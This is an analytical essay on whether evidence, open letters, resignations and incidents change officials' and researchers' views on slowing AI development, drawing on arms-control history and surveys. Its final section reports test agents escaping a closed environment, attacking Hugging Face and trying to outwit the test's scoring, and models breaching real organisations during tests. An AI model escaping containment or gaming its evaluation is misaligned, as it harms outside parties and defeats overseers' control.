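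Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried something similar on a much larger scale. They invited 2,346 state legislators to visit a website with estimates of opinion in their districts on prominent issues such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% looked at the estimates in the first of two experiments, and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Yet two-thirds of the legislators who answered a follow-up survey said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them.

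The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators the poll results directly, shortly before a vote, on an issue where they probably knew little about local opinion. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to visit a website to see the results, had no particular vote to prepare for, and had known for years where they stood on abortion. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. A campaigner with a poll on AI would probably do best to give each legislator their own district's figures on a specific bill just before the vote.

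Learning the facts about voters' circumstances may not change a politician's opinions. According to the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting this mistake did not change their views.

Correcting politicians' mistaken beliefs about their opponents has had more effect. Druckman, Kang and colleagues found that American legislators became less willing to break democratic rules when they learned that they had misjudged the other party (*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*). A player's choice in an assurance game also depends on what it expects its rival to do. But legislators have far less reliable information about a secret AI project in another country than about the other party, which they can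 observe every day.

### The scientists who opposed missile defence

A mayor who sends reminder letters can see within a year whether they bring in extra payments, stop if they don't, and ignore what neighbouring towns do. But a legislator who votes to slow AI gives up some growth now, may never learn whether the vote prevented a disaster, and will achieve little if other countries carry on. Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to make such a decision, so the nearest evidence comes from history. A similar case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles.

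In the early 1960s, most people thought missile defences were obviously good because they would save lives. A group of American scientists and strategists argued that they would make both countries less safe. If one side built a defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it, and both would have wasted a lot of money. In a crisis, a country with a defence might also be tempted to strike first, since it would only have to stop the few missiles its enemy had left.

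In his 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributes the treaty to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a theory of how something works and what governments should do about it. These experts, who worked at RAND and at universities such as Harvard and MIT, developed the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, and several advised President Kennedy's government or joined it. Officials adopted the ideas that suited their political needs and made them part of American policy. The ideas then reached the Soviet Union through meetings and negotiations, and eventually each government could expect the other to understand why defences were dangerous.

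Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* describes how the argument against missile defences reached the Soviet government. Soviet and American scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, which were private meetings on the dangers of nuclear weapons, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed at first, but over the next few years some accepted the argument and took it to their government. Evangelista thinks the Soviet political system made this kind of persuasion harder but more effective, because few people could reach the leadership, but hardly anyone could obstruct an idea once leaders had accepted it. American scientists could reach officials more easily, but their opponents also had easier access.

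Politicians don't always act on their beliefs, even when they can explain them well. In September 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave a speech explaining why a large missile defence would provoke an arms race, then announced a small one in the same speech, under pressure from Congress and the military. Three months earlier he had made his case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the idea that defensive weapons could be the problem.

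A simpler explanation for the treaty is that both governments were pursuing their interests. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and an attacker could overwhelm them more cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles, so it had less to lose from a freeze. It also had reason to fear American technology. Moscow agreed to talks in the summer of 1968, days after the US Senate voted to fund an American system. On this view, the Soviet leaders gave up a race they expected to lose, and would have done so even if no scientists had ever met.

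The timing fits both explanations, because the scientists' arguments and the American programme reached Moscow in the same few years. But cost alone doesn't determine policy. A government could have responded to an unreliable defence by spending more to improve it, as supporters of missile defence wanted. The scientists gave leaders a reason to respond to the weakness of defences with an agreement instead. Probably neither the argument nor the expense would have been enough alone.

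The agreement also required less than an AI slowdown would. Neither country had built a nationwide defence, and neither expected one to transform its economy. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, because missile defences needed large radars and launch sites. The treaty still let each side defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and did not limit the number of warheads. The argument never convinced all American leaders. Ronald Reagan proposed a vast new missile defence in 1983, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

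If Adler and Evangelista are right, people who want to slow the AI race should get experts who share their view into government, and give Chinese scientists whom their leaders already trust a chance to hear and test the argument. The treaty came eight years after the meeting in India. If the explanation based on interests is right, such work will achieve little until both governments think racing costs too much or that they might lose.

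## Whether shared statements change what others believe or say

The scientists who opposed missile defence mostly argued in private meetings and government offices, whereas people who fear AI have more often published statements and collected signatures. A signature shows colleagues, rivals and officials what the signatory thinks, though it adds nothing to the argument that AI is dangerous. Knowing what others think can matter if people have kept quiet because they thought few agreed with them.

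### Views that people think are rare

For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed young married men in Riyadh, where husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives took a job. In private, 87% thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure, without giving any new argument for women working. In that half, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

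Some people in the AI industry describe a similar silence. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but phrase their concerns mildly in the press, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Google and OpenAI staff tried to break such a silence with an open letter on military AI. They accused the US government of making each company fear that the others would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

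In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on a single person when people wait for others to act. Suppose ten researchers all want to sign a letter, but each waits until a certain number of others have signed. The first needs no other signatures, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first signs, which leads the second to sign, then the third, until all ten have signed.

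Suppose the second researcher needs two signatures instead of one. The first still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names, so nobody follows. Nine of the ten people are the same as before, and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but an outsider would conclude that the first group was united and that the second contained one eccentric.

A short list of names is therefore weak evidence that few people agree. In the model, all ten people in the second group would sign if the other nine did, so an organiser could get all ten signatures by collecting conditional promises in private and publishing every name at once.

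The July 2026 letter from AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out with more than a thousand names already on it, so nobody had to be the first to sign publicly. A copy of the list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). An anonymous signature protects the signer and raises the total, but colleagues can't tell whether it belongs to someone they respect. The number of anonymous signatures suggests that signing still felt risky to some, even though Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter. In 2024, six of the 13 current and former employees who signed a letter asking for the right to criticise their companies were anonymous, according to The Hill, so attitudes may have eased somewhat since then.

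Several signatories wanted the letter to create the common knowledge needed for a joint slowdown. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in the United States and China see that people at the other labs also want to slow down.

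### Five statements and who could sign them

The main statements about the race made very different requests. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised a letter asking for a pause. The Center for AI Safety later published a one-sentence statement on extinction, and the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026, and Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September.

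| Statement | Request | Supporters | People it would have been awkward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | Developers planning such models |
| Sentence on extinction, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | People who found extinction far-fetched |
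| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 early signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon | Companies trying to build superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI | 1,134 employees at launch | People opposed to any government role in the pace of AI |
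| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Resident outside evaluators, then limits agreed among companies and countries | One author, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis | People who want a halt |

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the first of the two 2023 statements, which called for a pause that would have required their companies to stop some of their work. They did sign the second, which came out ten weeks later. It was a 22-word warning about extinction and required nothing in particular from them.

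No leading developer announced a pause in response to the first letter. Musk signed it and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made "little sense" at the time because nobody could have used it well. He argues that models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

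The AI Safety Newsletter called the supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence a bipartisan coalition, but the heads of the leading AI developers did not sign it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, has similarly varied backers, including the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. Such a list can persuade a politician that a cause is safe with many kinds of voters, but an AI company can learn little from it about what its competitors would do.

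### What the July letter left out

*Pacing the Frontier* reached people whom the other statements had not. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains the letter's reach in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The drafters asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and did not spell out the existential danger. They also used the word "pacing", which people did not associate with earlier calls for a pause or shutdown. Mowshowitz thinks any stronger letter would have lost signatures.

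Soares went through the letter clause by clause and found most of it too soft. Its opening sentence says AI could make the future dramatically better but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He wrote that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it, and would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring.

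He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". A reader may take it to mean the recent break-ins by AI models, while a signatory may mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous, but says the ambiguity was deliberate and thinks it was the right choice.

The comments signatories left with their names show how much they disagreed despite signing the same statement. In akrolsmir's copy of the comments, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's project "insane and suicidal" as things stand. But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good and signed only because a planned attempt would be better than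 one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

When people sign the same statement for such different reasons, only its mildest reading becomes common knowledge. A Google executive can infer from the letter that many people at OpenAI want the option of slowing down, but not that OpenAI would slow down if Google did, which is what he would need to know in an assurance game.

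Granovetter's model helps explain why drafters are cautious. In the first group of ten, a stronger clause that made the second researcher hesitate would reduce the total from ten to one. Drafters can't see anyone's threshold, so they have reason to remove any phrase that might upset someone, but they may also remove phrases nobody would have minded. ControlAI's signatories in Parliament accepted the word "extinction", and AI employees may be easier to recruit than drafters assume.

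Mild wording also protects signatories less than it seems to. Gold reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*, that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down, but they had asked only for the means to do so later. Mowshowitz noticed that many opponents also ignored this distinction. An engineer who signed because the letter did not demand a slowdown might find that colleagues and relatives thought it did.

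### Who signed and who did not

The share of employees who signed varied widely between companies. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures with LinkedIn's staff counts on the evening of 28 July. About 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
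| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are higher where management supported the letter more publicly. Amodei signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Google did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment. Employees may have signed more readily because management approved, or Anthropic may have hired more people who were already worried. If management's approval did encourage employees to sign, the signatures are less independent than they look, because a single decision by management could have produced many of them.

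The letter also gained few names after its release. Willison later recorded 1,324 signatories, about 86% of whom had signed by launch. If thousands of employees had been waiting to see whether others agreed, one might expect more than 190 to sign after the release. Those who were waiting may have signed earlier, while the organisers were collecting names inside the companies, out of outsiders' view. But a simpler explanation is that most employees didn't support the letter strongly enough to sign it, or didn't care.

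The seniority of signatories may matter more than their overall number. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on prominent people, and the share of well-known researchers who signed was far above 4%. A junior researcher is likely to learn more about what is acceptable from a chief scientist's signature than from the signatures of fifty people they don't know.

### A resignation and the replies to it

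Coxon was also on the July list. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. In seven posts on 8 September, he announced his resignation and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. The first post had more than 172 million views by the time of The Week's report.

According to Free Press Journal, he said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt compelled to race because someone less careful might otherwise win. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies but not about preventing a global race, and he thought preventing one might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking researchers whether they would stay quiet because progress felt inevitable.

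Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also responded, putting the risk that AI kills everyone at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

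Hubinger and Williams had both signed the July letter, which mentions neither extinction nor any probability. In September they said much more in public. The resignation almost certainly prompted Hubinger to speak when he did, since he replied directly to Coxon's posts. This is good evidence that one person's public position can change what others say, but not that Coxon changed what they believed. His own account implies that his colleagues already held these views.

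Statements also differ in how much the speaker sacrifices to make them. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Coxon gave up his job and in November pledged to donate his equity. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

Coxon's resignation announcement received about 28 times as many views, by paddo's count, as Jan Leike's did in 2024, when he left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety. View counts are a poor measure of how many people agreed, but the contrast suggests that a statement's effect depends heavily on when people hear it. Coxon resigned after a summer of alarming incidents and six weeks after more than a thousand colleagues signed the letter.

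### Amodei's essay and his rivals

A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

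Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan's first step, admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. In Granovetter's model, a threshold is the number of others who must act before someone joins them, so Anthropic's threshold for this step was zero and OpenAI's was at most one. Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no such promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

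Amodei wrote that the limits on progress needed coordination across the industry, and that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. No company offered to go first. If each company will commit only after at least one other has, a statement of shared concern is not enough to start a chain of commitments, even if they all sign it sincerely.

Outsiders can react in opposite ways when rivals agree. The *Financial Times* argued that the world should listen when executives who had been competing fiercely said it was time to back off, while National Review's editors suspected the market leaders of wanting protection, as The Week reports. Both reactions are reasonable, because agreement among competitors is surprising if each would lose by slowing down alone, but less surprising if a joint slowdown would protect their position. Coxon's resignation is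 easier to interpret because he no longer had a position to protect.

Some politicians responded to the warnings. According to The Week, House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a planned recess to pass AI regulations, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models. In November one congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress before it regulated those companies, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). But politicians who already want rules have good reason to quote such warnings, and others can dismiss them, as Trump did.

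### Separating the statements from the events

The best-known statements came out close to events that might have changed minds anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter. Hinton left Google four weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week before the July letter. Organisers choose moments when people are paying attention, so future statements will probably also coincide with such events.

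Amodei writes that two things convinced him to call for a slower pace: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He doesn't list the July letter or Coxon's resignation as reasons. He may not know exactly what moved him, and a chief executive has reason to cite technical evidence rather than an employee's protest, but his account doesn't support the idea that either statement changed his beliefs.

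The letter influenced Amodei's language. He had signed it and took his title from it, and Altman repeated the phrase when agreeing with him. An attack by AI agents could have made both men more cautious, but it could not explain why they used the same words. Distinctive wording is therefore one of the few ways to separate a statement's influence from that of the news. The shared phrase also made agreement easier to express, since neither man had to adopt the other's slogan.

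The 2023 sentence has been reused more. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023. ControlAI uses it in its briefings, and Kestin and Soares used it in their Harvard survey. It is useful because it is short, asks for no policy, and was signed by the company heads. But people quoting it often doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. ControlAI could test whether it persuades lawmakers by showing it to only a random half of those it briefs.

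At least one person reported changing his mind because of a statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who publishes scenarios of AI development, became more optimistic that people would choose a safer course. He attributed this largely to the July letter and partly to other evidence from the previous two months, and stressed that his probabilities were guesses. He had learned that more people inside the companies would support restraint than he had thought, though his belief about the danger stayed the same. Common knowledge is supposed to change beliefs of the first kind, about what other people would support.

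### Experiments with expert consensus

Psychologists have tested whether people change their own views when they learn that experts agree. Most of this research concerns climate change. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) combined the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. On average, telling people about a scientific consensus raised their estimates of how many scientists agreed by 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12.

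In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it gave a more accurate estimate than about 68% of those who did not. It shifted their own beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would put the average reader ahead of only 52–54% of the control group. It did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made the message no more effective.

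An open letter about AI would probably change beliefs about the danger less than a climate message does, because it shows only how many people signed, not what share of all experts agree. A sceptic can point out that about 96% of the staff in Trask's count did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, even though many of them may never have seen it. AI experts also disagree widely about extinction, so readers of an honest summary of their views would learn that the question is open. The participants in these experiments were also members of the public, whereas AI researchers already know a good deal about what their colleagues think.

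But the experiments changed people's beliefs about what others think much more than they changed opinions on the subject itself. This suggests that statements might be less useful for convincing a sceptical senator that AI is dangerous than for reaching an executive who already fears AI but assumes that nobody else would agree to slow down. Like that executive, the Saudi husbands did not need persuading on the question itself.

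A letter from close colleagues might still change experts' own views, though nobody has tested this. Both sides in the eight-week adversarial collaboration treated their peers' opinions as something that could change their minds.

### When the signal is wrong

Common knowledge helps only if what people come to know is true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that to spread good practices, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because they admire a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite the practice to fit in at Anthropic, giving rival companies an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about it.

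Employees who want to slow down AI development may hide their views until a letter calling for it comes out, and those who disagree may have reason to hide theirs once the chief executive has signed it. If opponents sign anyway, the signatures would overstate support for slowing down, and a company that trusted them might expect more restraint from its rivals than it would get. An anonymous survey of the same employees before and after a letter could distinguish supporters who had started to say what they think from opponents who had stopped.

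By the end of November, the two leading companies had moved from asking for tools to proposing limits. Amodei suggested a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and a slower pace of development. He still rejected a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become. They also wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each of several thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

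Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they also complained that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. By then its rivals' leaders had signed or endorsed several statements, so OpenAI knew that they were worried, but not what they were doing about it. To help with this, OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

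Organisations that had asked for more saw the new proposals as a start. After world leaders discussed the race at the United Nations in September, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

The statements have done least to create common knowledge between the United States and China. About 98% of the July letter's first signatories worked for four American companies, and they addressed the US government. When Amodei proposed international coordination while also supporting American controls on chip exports, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Klingner had hoped that researchers in both countries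 would see that they agreed. The 2023 sentence came closer to showing this agreement, since its signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who could sign it without asking their government to give anything up.

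## Whether capability advances and incidents change minds

Amodei attributes his call for a slower pace to what AI systems had done, not to what other people had said. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most influential researchers, gave a similar explanation when they began to warn about AI in 2023. If events persuade people who aren't persuaded by arguments, campaigners may gain more by preparing for the next surprising event than by improving their arguments.

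Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews that month he explained that models such as GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any person, although they had far fewer connections than a human brain. Copies of a digital model can also share whatever one of them learns, which brains can't do. He had come to suspect that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence.

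Bengio says ChatGPT changed his expectations. In a TED talk quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he recalled expecting AI to take decades or centuries and said it might now take only a few years. He has acknowledged that he knew of the arguments about catastrophe earlier but paid them little attention.

Both men say they were surprised by how fast AI advanced. Arguments that a very capable system might escape human control had already been published, and the surprise gave the two men a reason to take them seriously. Without those arguments, they might have seen a chatbot that wrote good essays only as a success for their field.

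These accounts are weak evidence of what changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. Both men may misremember what they used to think, and a scientist would probably rather credit data than friends or newspapers. Hinton and Bengio are also famous partly because they changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on the same technology, saw the same models without changing his. He still thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, and told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

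### Expected dates and estimated risk

Surveys of many researchers avoid the problem of picking famous converts. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI*, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led all four. Researchers give the year by which they think it is 50% likely that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They also estimate how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

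The dates and the two most recent risk estimates in this table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away | Median risk of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

The 2016 risk figure comes from a slightly different question, about the chance that the long-run effect of such AI would be extremely bad.

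The expected date moved most between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. It came 12 years closer, while the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. Over the next year, the date moved only five years closer, but the median risk estimate doubled. Risk estimates therefore changed later than the expected date, and not in proportion to it.

The doubling of the median also exaggerates the change, since the average estimate rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few percent of respondents change their answers. In 2024, when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If that share had been slightly under half and everyone else had answered 5% or less, the median would have been 5%. In 2023, the share who answered 10% or more was between 38% and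 51%, depending on the wording.

Researchers could also consistently change their forecast of when advanced AI will arrive without changing their estimate of the risk, because the survey question about extinction has no deadline. Suppose someone is certain that advanced AI will arrive eventually and thinks there is a 10% chance it will then quickly destroy humanity. If she raises the chance of its arrival within ten years from 20% to 60%, her estimate of the risk in those ten years rises from 2% to 6%, but her estimate of the total risk stays at 10%. She now has much more reason to want action soon, but her answer to the survey question would be the same. Hinton did give a deadline when he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

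The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked about machines taking over every occupation, instead of every task, researchers gave a 50% chance that this would be possible by 2164 in the 2022 survey, by 2116 in 2023 and by 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years later than the one for tasks, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Neither date deserves much trust as a forecast, but both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, which makes it more likely that researchers really came to expect faster progress.

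AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each round, so the series doesn't follow individuals. The 2023 round covered 2,778 researchers, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For the next round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses. About 10% of recipients replied, and it analysed 1,580 answers. The field grew quickly in those years, and newcomers may hold different opinions from earlier researchers. Staff of frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their companies publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample.

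Researchers also disagree more than an average shows. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analysed the 1,321 answers researchers gave to the general question in 2023. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Scientific American* published a critical article on that round, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but Grace thinks critics misunderstand and underrate her methods.

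People who put the risk at 10% may still worry mostly about other things. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk first, Portfolio reports. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

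Despite the higher estimates, most researchers still did not favor slower AI development. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. Support for a much slower pace grew from 5% to 9%.

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey results in September 2026, while Coxon's resignation was in the news, and campaigners and journalists quoted them in the debate that followed. But researchers had answered the survey in December 2024, so their answers can't show how anyone responded to the events of 2026.

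### A panel that can follow the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and checks each one after its date has passed. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the panel could show whether individuals change their minds. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. The public expects even less. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

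Some of the panel's results are easy to misread. One question asked members to guess what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed as in a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, but corrected its report after a critic pointed out the mistake. The expected share and the probability can differ widely. A member who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, even though she thought the scenario had no chance of winning a majority.

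The panel's forecasts for 2026 do suggest that members connect some dangers to speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. When the forecast did not assume rapid progress, the median expert expected little change. An expert who became convinced that progress would be rapid should therefore worry more about democracy, regardless of her views on extinction.

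Forecasters disagreed about what it meant when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026. Some saw it as proof that dangerous models had arrived and that governments would soon restrict them. Others argued that governments would have less reason to act if companies restrained themselves.

Experts were already worried before the summer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. But their definition of a catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion, which would be far less severe than extinction.

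### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI programs that can act on their own, could carry out cyberattacks. Agents that were supposed to stay in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know it was happening, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

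OpenAI later invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test awarded points and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

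Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three real organisations since April during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In August Anthropic published an experiment in which a model attacked infrastructure and stole credentials in a simulation.

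These incidents are weak evidence about extinction. Even Hubinger said the risk from current models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Even a careful observer might therefore change their estimate of extinction risk only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attack was 90% likely by now in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% likely in one that isn't. Someone who had put the risk at 10% should raise it to about 14%, and someone at 0.4% to about 0.6%. But the attack could still change their views on policy a great deal. An official who had assumed that companies could keep their own tests under control would have to drop that assumption, whatever she thought about extinction.

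### Before and after July

The table lists what some prominent people and groups said about the danger in 2026 and the reasons they gave.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Bengio | Unacceptable to deploy models that could evade human control | Such models are "on the horizon" |
| 9 July | AI Futures Project | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | The world needs time to get ready |
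| About 21 July | OpenAI | Disclosed the attack on Hugging Face | – |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies | Develop the means to slow AI | Progress could outrun understanding and control |
| 28 July | Altman | AI development may have to slow | The attack and the new rate of progress |
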